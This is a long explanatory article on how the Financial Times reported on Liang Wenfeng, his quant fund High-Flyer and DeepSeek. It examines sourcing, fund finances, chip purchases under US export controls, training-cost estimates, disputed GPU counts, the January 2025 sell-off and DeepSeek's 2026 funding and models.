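# Ryan McMorrow and the Financial Times on Liang Wenfeng, High-Flyer and the origins of DeepSeek

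## The three articles and the company they describe

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that makes large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, previously co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computers to choose its trades, and High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. Most people outside China first heard of either firm in the last week of January 2025. On 27 January, a week after DeepSeek released a model called R1, investors sold technology shares heavily. The South China Morning Post put the loss at nearly $1 trillion, including $600 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. DeepSeek's app also displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, as The Irish Times noted in *The global AI race* (2025).

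About seven months earlier, on 9 June 2024, the Financial Times (FT) had published an article by Ryan McMorrow on High-Flyer and its move into AI. McMorrow tied the article to DeepSeek-V2, a model released the month before. The AI news digest Ben's Bites listed the article as the story of how a hedge fund had built an open-source model that was cheaper than its rivals and among the best in the world.

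High-Flyer was already publicly known by then. Bloomberg had covered it as a trading firm since at least 2020, and *AI in Asset Management and Rebellion Research* (2022), a paper about an American fund manager that uses AI, lists it among that manager's competitors. Other Western journalists noticed its models too. Later that June, The Information reported on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model for generating computer code, and named High-Flyer as the company behind it. High-Flyer said the model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on several standard tests.

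The June article is valuable mainly because McMorrow wrote it when DeepSeek was one Chinese laboratory among many. Everyone who wrote about Liang after January 2025 knew that his bet had succeeded, which made it hard to describe the risk fairly. Quant funds that had turned to AI later became a familiar subject, and by April 2025 Caixin Global (2025) was treating them as an incubator for China's AI models.

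### The articles and their authors

The FT's account of Liang and his companies rests chiefly on three pieces:

- 9 June 2024: "The Chinese quant fund-turned-AI pioneer", by Ryan McMorrow.
- 24 January 2025: "How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley", by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu.
- 31 January 2025: "Liang Wenfeng, the DeepSeek founder panicking the tech world", by Eleanor Olcott.

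McMorrow writes about technology in China for the FT, from early-stage start-ups to the country's largest companies. He previously worked in Beijing for Agence France-Presse and The New York Times. Olcott is the paper's China technology correspondent, also in Beijing, and was previously a China policy analyst at the research firm TS Lombard, according to her World Economic Forum profile. Wu is Hong Kong bureau chief and Asia technology correspondent. She returned to journalism after a decade of investing in Chinese start-ups, according to her Marketing Society profile.

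The three articles are easy to confuse, which can lead readers to credit McMorrow with lines he did not write. The most widely repeated FT material on Liang comes from Olcott and Wu. Fortune (2025) relied on their article for the story of how Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand when it introduced him to its readers on 27 January. Two days later Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, repeated a remark that Olcott and Wu had obtained from one of Liang's business partners. The Australian Financial Review reprinted their article under both their names, with a new headline about a "nerdy" billionaire.

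Citations of the June article name only McMorrow, and without any trace of a second name on the byline, it is best attributed to him. According to an FT podcast, Olcott first wrote about DeepSeek that same summer, which might suggest a joint byline, but she may have written something separate or helped with the June article without sharing the byline. The FT credits smaller contributions in a line at the foot of an article, where a citation would miss them. McMorrow is credited this way, for "additional reporting", on a September 2024 article about Chinese venture capital by Olcott and Wang Xueqiao.

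On 19 October, four months after McMorrow's article, Olcott (2024) reported in the FT on how Chinese groups were cutting the cost of their models. She used DeepSeek as a supporting example, naming it as one of several start-ups that had lowered prices by using smaller data sets and hiring cheap but skilled engineers. The interview and most of the figures were about a different start-up, 01.ai, whose head, Lee Kai-Fu, once ran Google in China. The article links to McMorrow's but doesn't mention Liang or High-Flyer.

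No DeepSeek article from December 2024 onwards has surfaced under McMorrow's name. He may still have written some, because other outlets often credit the newspaper without naming the reporter. Fortune (2026), for instance, named no reporter when it cited the FT in April 2026 for the news that DeepSeek wanted outside money to keep its researchers from leaving. The January 2025 quotations about Liang come from reporting by Olcott and Wu, or by Olcott alone.

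### Terms the articles take for granted

A hedge fund invests pooled money, usually from institutions and wealthy clients, with more freedom than an ordinary fund. In a quantitative hedge fund, or quant fund, mathematical models and computers choose the trades instead of human managers. Liang made much the same distinction in a speech in August 2019. He said a fund is quantitative if a method, rather than a person, makes the investment decisions, and that a quant fund has servers where other funds have portfolio managers.

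In the 2019 speech, which Geopolitechs carries in English, Liang said that China's large quant firms each had only 10 to 20 billion yuan (roughly $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion at the time) in assets under management, the total money a firm invests. He thought that a Chinese fund could one day reach a trillion yuan. Quant firms took all ten places in a ranking of the best-performing large Chinese hedge-fund firms of 2025, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder's High-Flyer ranks among China's top hedge-fund firms*.

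A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, but they also suit AI training, which consists largely of simple arithmetic repeated across enormous tables of numbers. Nvidia's A100, H800 and H100 are the GPUs that come up most often in accounts of DeepSeek. WIRED reported in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* that the fund High-Flyer spent years stockpiling GPUs and building supercomputers to analyse financial data.

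The US began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened these export controls since. In November 2024 Olcott reported that, despite these controls, US-based entities belonging to Chinese technology companies could still use high-end chips in US data centres. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce had proposed a rule requiring cloud providers to verify who was training models on their machines.

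DeepSeek releases its models with "open weights", which means that others can download them, run them on their own computers and adapt them. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how a model responds. DeepSeek does not publish its training data, so "open source", the term used in the Ben's Bites listing and in much of the press, somewhat overstates what the company releases.

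### From High-Flyer to R1

Fortune and WIRED say High-Flyer was founded in 2015, while others count from 2016. The fund operates through two firms registered with China's fund industry association, one dating from 2015 and the other, a limited partnership in Ningbo, from February 2016. The fund's name also varies between accounts. "High-Flyer Quant" usually means the mainland business, while "High-Flyer Capital Management", which appears in The Information's report, matches the name of a Hong Kong subsidiary that the group set up in 2019.

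The founders started earlier than either date implies. Liang and fellow students at Zhejiang University began gathering market data during the financial crisis of 2008, and he started a first investment company with one of them, Xu Jin, in 2013. Baptista, a Reuters reporter, described DeepSeek's seemingly overnight success in 2025 as more than a decade in the making.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Liang and his partners set up the first of High-Flyer's two registered firms |
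| February 2016 | The Ningbo partnership follows |
| 2019 | High-Flyer creates a unit for AI research |
| 14 April 2023 | High-Flyer announces a separate body to work on artificial general intelligence |
| May 2023 | High-Flyer names the new body DeepSeek |
| 17 July 2023 | DeepSeek becomes a company in its own right |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek releases its first models, one for computer code and one for general text |
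| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2, the model behind McMorrow's article |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |

DeepSeek's declared goal from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. High-Flyer said in April 2023 that it would not use the new organization's work to trade shares. The following month, Yu Lili (于丽丽) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) that DeepSeek meant to go beyond copying ChatGPT and investigate general intelligence itself.

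V3 is a general language model that answers questions, writes and translates. DeepSeek built R1 on top of it as a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. This helps most in mathematics, science and programming. R1 came out less than a month after V3, and Olcott and Wu published their article four days after R1's release.

### What the reporters had to go on

Liang rarely gave interviews. In a late January 2025 story, carried by Fidelity as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, Reuters counted only two media interviews with him, both by the Chinese outlet Waves, in 2023 and 2024. Reuters asked for an interview and got no reply. WIRED sent several inquiries, also got no reply, and relied on the published interviews and conversations with experts on Chinese AI.

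If the Reuters count is right, Liang had given the FT no on-the-record interview when the first two articles appeared. Olcott's profile came out a few days after the count, so the count does not cover it. But the details that later writers took from the profile point to other informants, such as teachers and people from his home district. There is no sign that he spoke to the paper for any of the three articles.

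McMorrow also had only one long interview to draw on in which Liang explained himself. Yu's article for Waves appeared in May 2023, before DeepSeek had released a model, and the second Waves interview came out in July 2024, a month after McMorrow published. His colleagues Olcott and Wu had both interviews, and an English translation of the second had been circulating since November. In it Liang talked about V2, his reasons for releasing models openly and the people he hired.

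The reporters otherwise relied on people around Liang and on figures that others could check. McMorrow's article compares High-Flyer's returns with the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares, and anyone with the same data can repeat the comparison. Company registrations, which give the dates of the two High-Flyer firms and of DeepSeek, are equally solid. The business partner whom Olcott and Wu quoted is a less solid source. The partner is anonymous and was recalling early impressions of Liang in the week that Liang became famous, and people tend to remember someone more favourably after that person has succeeded.

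Anonymity of this kind is common in reporting on Chinese business and doesn't by itself count against the article. For its September 2024 piece on venture capital, the FT spoke to 11 executives at investment firms, as well as academics and entrepreneurs, and most would not give their names because they were not authorised to speak for their investors. Liang and the people who knew him had reason to be careful. Desmond Shum, a former property developer who has written a book about wealth and power in China, told Olcott and Wang that successful entrepreneurs there could expect to be closely monitored, including in what they said in public.

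## The June 2024 article: how a hedge fund came to pay for an AI laboratory

Later histories of High-Flyer cite McMorrow's article for its reporting on the firm's use of AI and its funds' performance. He reported that all of the firm's trading strategies used AI by 2021, which led people to compare it with Renaissance Technologies, the American quant firm that the mathematician James Simons founded. He also reported that High-Flyer's funds had beaten the CSI 300 index from 2018 until a regulatory crackdown on quant funds in February 2024, and had trailed the index by 4 percentage points since then.

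McMorrow could have dated High-Flyer's use of AI even earlier. In June 2020 its chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, was already calling it a hedge fund that relied fully on AI, though he was promoting his own firm. The interview is available in English as Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. The comparison with Renaissance has lasted, and in September 2026 a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *到底是不是量化惹的祸？*, named Liang, Simons and Edward Thorp, another American pioneer, as the three landmarks of quantitative investing.

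The 4-point shortfall is harder to interpret. It covers about four months at most, a short time to judge a fund. The choice of index also matters, because High-Flyer measured its flagship product against the CSI 500, an index of mid-sized companies. When large companies do better than mid-sized ones, such a fund will trail the CSI 300 even if it picks shares well.

### How the fund traded and grew

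Unlike most founders of Chinese quant funds, Liang and his fellow students had never traded abroad or for an institution, according to a Bloomberg story that TechCentral carried in January 2025. They first tried picking investments by judgement, then tried arbitrage (profiting from price gaps between related assets), and settled on a systematic approach only in 2015.

Their first model used factors based on price and trading volume. A factor is a measurable feature of a share that may help predict its return, such as how much its price has risen in the past month. In the simplest models, each factor has a fixed weight, the computer adds up the weighted factors to score each share, and the fund buys the shares with the highest scores.

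A sum with fixed weights treats heavy trading after a sharp fall in price the same as heavy trading after a rise, though the two may mean quite different things. In 2016 the founders turned to machine learning, which can find such combinations of factors in past data without anyone specifying them in advance. Lu said it helped the firm discover new factors and connections between factors that a linear formula would miss. High-Flyer built machine learning into its products in 2018, and by 2020 Lu was describing deep neural networks, the many-layered models that also underlie chatbots, as the core of its method.

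Better predictions make money only if other investors trade on worse ones, and China had plenty of such investors. Fortune, citing The New York Times, reported that High-Flyer profited from the impulsive trading of small private investors, who dominate the country's stock market. High-Flyer claimed in a 2020 marketing brochure that its flagship product had beaten the CSI 500 by a combined 120 percentage points in three years. Figures from the data provider Simu Paipaiwang also show strong results, with at least five High-Flyer funds beating their benchmarks by more than 20% on average over the five years to early 2025.

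Investors put in large sums, and by 2021 High-Flyer was several times the size Liang had given for a large Chinese quant firm in his 2019 speech. Bloomberg put its peak at more than 90 billion yuan, and Fortune's figure of $13.79 billion for the end of 2021 is slightly less. Xu (徐) wrote in *从梁文锋到王琛* that the firm had passed 100 billion yuan, but also treated this as a rumour in the same article.

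A fund that grows this large moves prices against itself when it buys or sells, and it runs out of good trades big enough to matter. In December 2021, after record losses at some funds, High-Flyer apologised to its investors, writing, "We feel deeply guilty." It said its AI had chosen sound shares but mistimed its trades, and had taken on more risk when the market was swinging. It also admitted it had grown too fast and its strategies had become too alike. More than 100 of its products had fallen by over 10%.

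High-Flyer stopped taking new money and said it would shrink. Three months later its head of marketing advised clients who disliked volatility to withdraw. By January 2025 its assets had dropped to around 60 billion yuan.

In October 2024 High-Flyer announced that it would end its market-neutral products and concentrate on "long-only" funds, which simply own shares. A market-neutral fund buys the shares it expects to do well and bets against the market as a whole, so it earns only the difference between the two. Chinese shares surged that autumn, and the bets against the market lost heavily. A long-only fund gains much more in a rising market but has no protection in a falling one.

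### Turning trading profits into research money

A hedge fund usually charges its clients an annual fee on the money it manages and takes a share of any gains. A 1% fee on 60 billion yuan, for example, would bring in 600 million yuan a year, or somewhat over $80 million. The firm pays its traders, programmers and electricity bills out of its income, and its owners can spend the rest as they like. Liang told interviewers that DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer's research and development budget. A year of fees in this example would not have covered High-Flyer's second computing cluster, which cost about 1 billion yuan.

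The share of gains can bring in far more. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, the second-best result among large Chinese quant firms. Aigazine, a small website, estimated High-Flyer's annual fee income at more than $700 million by applying the industry's usual terms of 1% of assets and 20% of gains. The estimate fits the reported return. If the funds ended the year with $10 billion and took in no new money, they gained about $3.6 billion, and 20% of that is roughly $720 million before the 1% fee.

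This estimate assumes that High-Flyer manages other people's money on standard terms, which may not be true. Xu wrote that people in the industry have long believed that an unusually high share of the fund's capital is its own. The owners pay any fee on that capital to themselves, so the estimate overstates what clients pay. But the owners also keep the whole gain on their own capital instead of a fifth of it, so the sum available for research could be well above $700 million in a good year.

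Estimates of the fund's current size differ too much to settle the question. High-Flyer managed about $10 billion (roughly 70 billion yuan) at the end of 2025. Xu cited an industry estimate that it had reached 140 billion yuan by July 2026. Investment gains could not have doubled the fund in that time, and it was closed to new clients. Xu acknowledged that the higher estimate may include the firm's own money and that of related companies.

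Trading profits are also an erratic source of money for a laboratory. Chinese shares fell steeply in July 2026, and Li (李) reported in *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) that all nine High-Flyer products listed on a fund-ranking site lost more than 20% that month. Eight of the nine were then down for the year. In its commentary, Huxiu put the average July loss on similar funds at about 20%, and blamed it partly on too many firms following the same price trends and selling at once.

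### Curiosity or regulation

Liang told Yu in a 2023 interview that High-Flyer, a successful trading firm, was spending its profits on general AI mainly out of curiosity. The firm had announced its plans that April in a similar spirit, quoting a line it attributed to the film director François Truffaut about being "insanely ambitious, and insanely sincere". Founders of other quant funds gave a more practical explanation. According to Caixin Global, they see their firms as research organisations that work with data, and AI as a natural next step.

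The rival explanation is that trading had become harder. GMT8 Press' *From Trading Floors to Tech Labs* attributes the quant funds' move into AI research to market pressure, tighter regulation of algorithmic trading and shrinking returns. Quant funds were certainly under pressure by 2024. That July, as commentators called for a ban on algorithmic trading, High-Flyer published a defence of quant funds, saying it held sound companies for long periods and traded against irrational swings.

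High-Flyer turned to AI before the crackdown of February 2024, so the crackdown cannot have been the cause. By then the firm had used machine learning for about eight years and had run an AI research unit for nearly five. DeepSeek had been a separate company for seven months and had already released its first models. Later writers took two findings from McMorrow's article, both about AI and returns, and readers could easily mistake one for the cause of the other.

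The fund's troubles may still have affected when Liang acted on his interest in AI. High-Flyer announced its general AI project in April 2023, some 16 months after the apology, when it had stopped accepting new money and its assets were falling. Bloomberg described Liang as laying the groundwork for DeepSeek while the firm dealt with that crisis. A fund that can't take on more clients has spare talent and fewer uses for its profits, which would make a new venture more attractive. But High-Flyer had amassed 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, when its assets were at their peak, so Liang's interest in AI most likely came long before the troubles.

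### Liang brings in outside money

Liang had unusual freedom because he owned the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek. A representative of one quant firm told Caixin Global that Chinese venture capitalists favour straightforward business models, unlike the Americans who backed OpenAI. A laboratory with no plan for making money would have struggled to raise money from them. Baptista reported that when Waves asked Liang in July 2024 whether High-Flyer would split off DeepSeek and list it on a stock exchange, he replied that there were no immediate plans to raise money.

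He held to this for almost two years. In June 2026 DeepSeek completed its first outside funding round, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang was the biggest investor, putting in around 20 billion yuan of his own money, according to Jiang's South China Morning Post report, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Collecting that much in fees would take 33 years at the 600 million yuan a year in the illustration above, and about four years even at Aigazine's estimate for the exceptional year of 2025. If the money came from High-Flyer, most of it was probably Liang's share of trading gains.

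Big Chinese companies made the other large contributions. According to *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026), from the financial site JRJ (金融界), the internet company Tencent contributed about 10 billion yuan, the battery maker CATL and its affiliates 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and two investment firms 3 billion each. A state fund for the AI industry put in just under 1 billion.

Sources disagree on DeepSeek's valuation in the round. Jiang's source put it at about 400 billion yuan ($59.2 billion), including the new money. A July Bloomberg story, published in The Straits Times as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models* (2026), put it at $50 billion. The two figures would nearly agree if Bloomberg's left out the new money, but Huxiu's range of 338 to 350 billion yuan includes that money and fits Bloomberg's figure, not Jiang's. All of these valuations are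 far above the $10 billion reported in April.

Investors got very little say in return. All except the state fund had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which holds the stake in DeepSeek. According to JRJ, they have no votes in the company, though they get early access to its financial information and a preferential right to invest in later rounds. Huxiu adds that they can't sell for five years. Bloomberg estimated that Liang still owned about 78% of DeepSeek afterwards. His stake in High-Flyer is less well documented; Bloomberg assumed it was 51% in January 2025.

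Liang had plenty of money of his own, but he sought outside investment largely to keep staff. DeepSeek's employees held share options, but without outside investors there was no market price to show what the options were worth, and JRJ reported that rivals had lured away several core researchers. High-Flyer's funds had a bad July, but that can't explain the decision because the round had closed a month earlier.

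DeepSeek was soon raising money again. It first sought 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, and finally about 100 billion ($15 billion), with Tencent and CATL again among the main investors, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), which drew on Reuters and Bloomberg. The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that the round was complete. By then Liang had told investors that DeepSeek's sales were running at $1 billion a year. That is more than Aigazine's estimate of High-Flyer's fees, but it projects recent sales over a full year.

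DeepSeek is now preparing the listing that Liang had no plans for in 2024. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a share sale on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's section for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). The bank had begun examining DeepSeek's books but had not signed the formal agreement that starts the pre-listing process, according to JRJ's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who in October expected a possible listing early in 2027.

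## The 24 January 2025 article: chips, cost and the surprise in Silicon Valley

Seven months after McMorrow explained where Liang's money came from, Olcott and Wu reported what Liang had bought with it. Their article appeared in the week of R1's release. They wrote that he began buying thousands of Nvidia GPUs in 2021 for an AI side project, which people around him saw as an odd hobby. One of his business partners recalled first meeting a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked about training his own models on a cluster of 10,000 chips wired together to work as one machine.

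The partner and his colleagues didn't take Liang seriously. Liang could say only that he wanted to build it and that it would be "a game change". They thought only giants such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could do that. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) quotes the partner's remarks at length.

Olcott and Wu also wrote that DeepSeek worked on a tight budget and published its methods. Industry insiders told them that a laboratory willing to share its breakthroughs was a dangerous competitor. The worry makes sense because a company that sells access to its models will struggle to charge a premium for abilities that others can download.

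### When Liang bought the chips

By Liang's account, the buying began well before 2021. He told Yu in 2023 that High-Flyer had started with a single card, had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019, and then went to 10,000. An AI-generated digest of a Caixin Global (2025) cover story also describes the firm quietly stockpiling Nvidia chips from 2019.

High-Flyer put most of these chips into two supercomputers. Fire-Flyer I had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan, while Fire-Flyer II had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan. Lungo's *Flying high* (2025) dates the two machines to 2019 and 2021. So 2021 is the right year for the largest purchase, which increased High-Flyer's stock of GPUs about tenfold, but Liang had started buying them earlier.

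Fire-Flyer II's total cost came to about 100,000 yuan per GPU, compared with about 180,000 for Fire-Flyer I, even though its A100 chips were newer and faster. DeepSeek's engineers explained some of the saving in a 2024 paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. They had bought A100s that plug into standard server slots instead of Nvidia's ready-made systems, and said this gave them nearly the same performance at half the cost.

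"Side project" is a fair description of Liang's ambition, but it fits the hardware less well. WIRED noted that the Fire-Flyer machines analysed the fund's financial data, so they would have been useful even if Liang had never trained a language model.

High-Flyer acquired its chips legally because it made its big purchase about a year before the export controls, which covered the A100, began. Lungo counted four other Chinese firms with as many chips.

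But DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, not those A100s. The H800 did not exist in 2021. Nvidia designed it for China after the first export rules, slowing the connections between chips to stay within the limits. According to Neuron Makers, an online book, DeepSeek stocked up on H800s before October 2023, when the US banned those too.

Some readers of the FT's reporting missed that DeepSeek needed a second round of chip buying for V3, in 2023, after the 2021 purchase. heise online's *Deepseek from China puts Silicon Valley under pressure* suggested that the A100s Liang had bought years earlier "for his hobby" might explain how a Chinese company could have enough chips. Those older machines gave his engineers years of practice in running a large cluster, and DeepSeek later said that it had used A100s for early experiments on smaller models.

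### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's reputation for thrift comes largely from a cost estimate in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company multiplied the GPU-hours used in training (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800 chip.

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
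| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which teaches it to answer usefully | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek ran the training on 2,048 H800s, so it would have taken about 57 days if every chip ran without a break. heise online noted that Meta had used around eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek on its large Llama model.

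DeepSeek said the total left out its earlier research and its trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries. Because DeepSeek owned its chips, the $2 an hour is a notional rent. A laboratory without a cluster could pay that rate, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek had spent on hardware.

The missing costs are probably much larger than the published one. Cunningham estimated in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. If that was true of V3, the computing for the whole project would have cost at least $28 million at the same rental rate. Fire-Flyer II alone cost about $155 million at 2021 exchange rates, nearly 28 times the published cost of V3.

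"Tight budget" therefore describes V3's final training run well, but not the laboratory. Olcott and Wu themselves reported that DeepSeek paid its recruits about as well as ByteDance did. DeepSeek was still short of resources compared with the leading American laboratories. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that the company put its computing power at around a twentieth of theirs.

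DeepSeek did not give a cost for R1 until September 2025, when it published a paper on the model in *Nature*. The figure was $294,000, for about 147,000 GPU-hours on 512 H800s, again at $2 an hour. This covers only turning V3 into a reasoning model. Adding the cost of training V3 brings the total to about $5.87 million, with the same exclusions as before.

Some critics suspected that DeepSeek had saved money by learning from its rivals' models. heise online reported that Chetan Puttagunta, of the venture capital firm Benchmark, had suggested DeepSeek might have used distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek's chatbot also sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. That is weak evidence of distillation, because the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's output and any model trained on web pages will pick some of it up. DeepSeek gave much the same explanation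 during the *Nature* review and denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek has never published a full count of its chips. It used 2,048 H800s for V3 and 512 for R1, but it could have owned many more.

The best-known outside estimate of DeepSeek's chip supply came from Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In November 2024 he said DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the much weaker H20, which was made for the Chinese market. Patel gave no evidence at first. At the end of January 2025 his firm broke the estimate down into about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, shared between DeepSeek and High-Flyer. SemiAnalysis relied on its own industry research and did not publish sales or shipping records.

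Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, made a more serious charge when he told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. He too offered no evidence. According to Xataka On's *From Algorithmic Trader to AI Innovator*, Wang thought DeepSeek had more chips than it could openly admit to. US rules barred the H100 from China, whereas DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally until October 2023, and H20s were still legal when Wang spoke.

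Chinese specialists who met privately that month thought DeepSeek was short of chips. According to Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, they said it might achieve even more with 100,000 or 200,000 GPUs. Rentry's *DeepSeek interview 2025 01 27* (2025), an anonymous text that seems to record the same meeting, includes the argument that DeepSeek had bought no forbidden GPUs and so "should have few chips". This argument was based on the company's reputation for following the rules, and nobody at the meeting seems to have known how many chips it had.

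In June 2025 an unnamed US official sided with Wang, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the export controls. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official produced no proof, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in denying that the controls had been breached.

The best evidence since then comes from remarks that Liang did not mean to become public. In May 2026 he spoke to investors for nearly four hours, and a transcript spread online that July. Huxiu published it with a warning that software had transcribed and edited the text and that DeepSeek had not confirmed it. Li Lei (李蕾) and Wen Menghua (温梦华), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (2026), reported that institutions which had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after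 viral posts* that DeepSeek then suspended its second funding round within days, which suggests that the leak was real and unwelcome.

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, and that most of it had arrived in the previous two months. So before the spring of 2026, it had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000. Patel's estimate of 50,000 Hopper GPUs includes H20s, which do only about 15% as much arithmetic as H100s, so it comes to roughly 24,500 H100 equivalents. That is still more than twice the earlier total that Liang's remarks imply.

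Liang was raising money to buy computing power, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. The published accounts don't explain how he worked out the equivalents or whether he counted rented chips. But misleading investors about the company's main asset would have been a serious risk, and his figure is more direct evidence than any supporting the higher estimates. Patel's estimate was most likely too high, and Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s looks even further off.

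### The market fall and the travels of a quotation

The FT published Olcott and Wu's article on a Friday, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% the following Monday, 27 January. The resulting loss in its market value was a one-day record, according to The Nightly's *How DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng caused a trillion-dollar tech wipe-out*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3% and the broader S&P 500 fell 1.8%. Constellation Energy, a power company that had gained from data centres' demand for electricity, fell 20%.

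Investors feared that the AI industry would need less equipment than they had assumed. Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China's DeepSeek*, wrote that DeepSeek's efficiency raised doubts about the need for vast spending on Nvidia's latest chips. If that spending was unnecessary, the industry would also need less electricity, which explains why a power company's shares fell even further than Nvidia's.

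DeepSeek had published the V3 cost a month earlier without setting off such a panic. R1's abilities and the attention were new. heise online thought that praise from the investor Marc Andreessen might have helped. The FT article was part of that attention, but there is no evidence that it in particular helped cause the sell-off.

Liang's later remarks expose a weakness in the investors' reasoning. He told his backers in 2026 that lower costs let a laboratory train a larger model on the same chips, and that only a lack of computing power kept DeepSeek from building bigger ones. A developer short of computing power will use an efficiency gain to do more with the chips it has, and will still want to buy more.

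The business partner's remark changed as other outlets reused it. Lazarus cut the opening words, "When we first met him", and the admission that the partner hadn't taken Liang seriously, so a memory of a first meeting reads like a description of Liang in 2025. Two days later Fortune (2025) wrote that some people had dismissed Liang because of his "demure disposition", but the partner's reason was that Liang couldn't explain his vision. The Nightly's story, which came from the Daily Mail, mentioned a "terrible haircut" as if it were the writer's own observation.

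The 2021 date spread in a similar way. Prothom Alo's *DeepSeek, Chinese AI startup roiling US tech giants* credits it to the FT and notes that a local media report gave a similar account. A copy of Wikipedia's article *Liang Wenfeng* states it as fact and changes "game change" to "game changer". Most reports of the date repeat Olcott and Wu, but a reader may mistake them for independent confirmation.

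### DeepSeek's models and chips in late 2026

DeepSeek's main model at the start of December 2026 was V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek (2026) released on 10 September. It has 552 billion parameters but activates only 8 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads and 16 billion for each one it writes. V3 had 671 billion and activated 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek said the new model outperformed its larger V4-Pro, and began sending V4-Pro's traffic to V4.1-Flash until a successor, V4.1-Pro, was ready.

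The model is cheap to use. DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak times, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). DeepSeek also published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. Early outside tests suggested that the model's advantage over its American rivals was value for money rather than a clear lead in ability.

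DeepSeek now runs much of its service on Chinese chips. By January 2025, the FT had reported that Huawei was working with DeepSeek to adapt models trained on Nvidia GPUs so that Huawei's Ascend chips could handle inference, or running a finished model to answer users, according to a market story reposted in Kowatek's *Why the markets are freaking out about Chinese AI newcomer DeepSeek*. The two companies announced joint programming tools for Ascend on 30 September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

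Then in December DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950, along with figures from two hours of normal operation. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that requests averaged about 98,000 tokens and that the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds. Much of that speed came from caching, which reuses work from text the system has already processed. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper.

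Training is harder than inference to move from Nvidia chips to Ascends. Cunningham estimated that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the inference work of three to five Ascends but the training work of eight to ten, because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication across the cluster. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. Cunningham found no proof that this included pre-training, the most demanding stage, and thought DeepSeek still kept its Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

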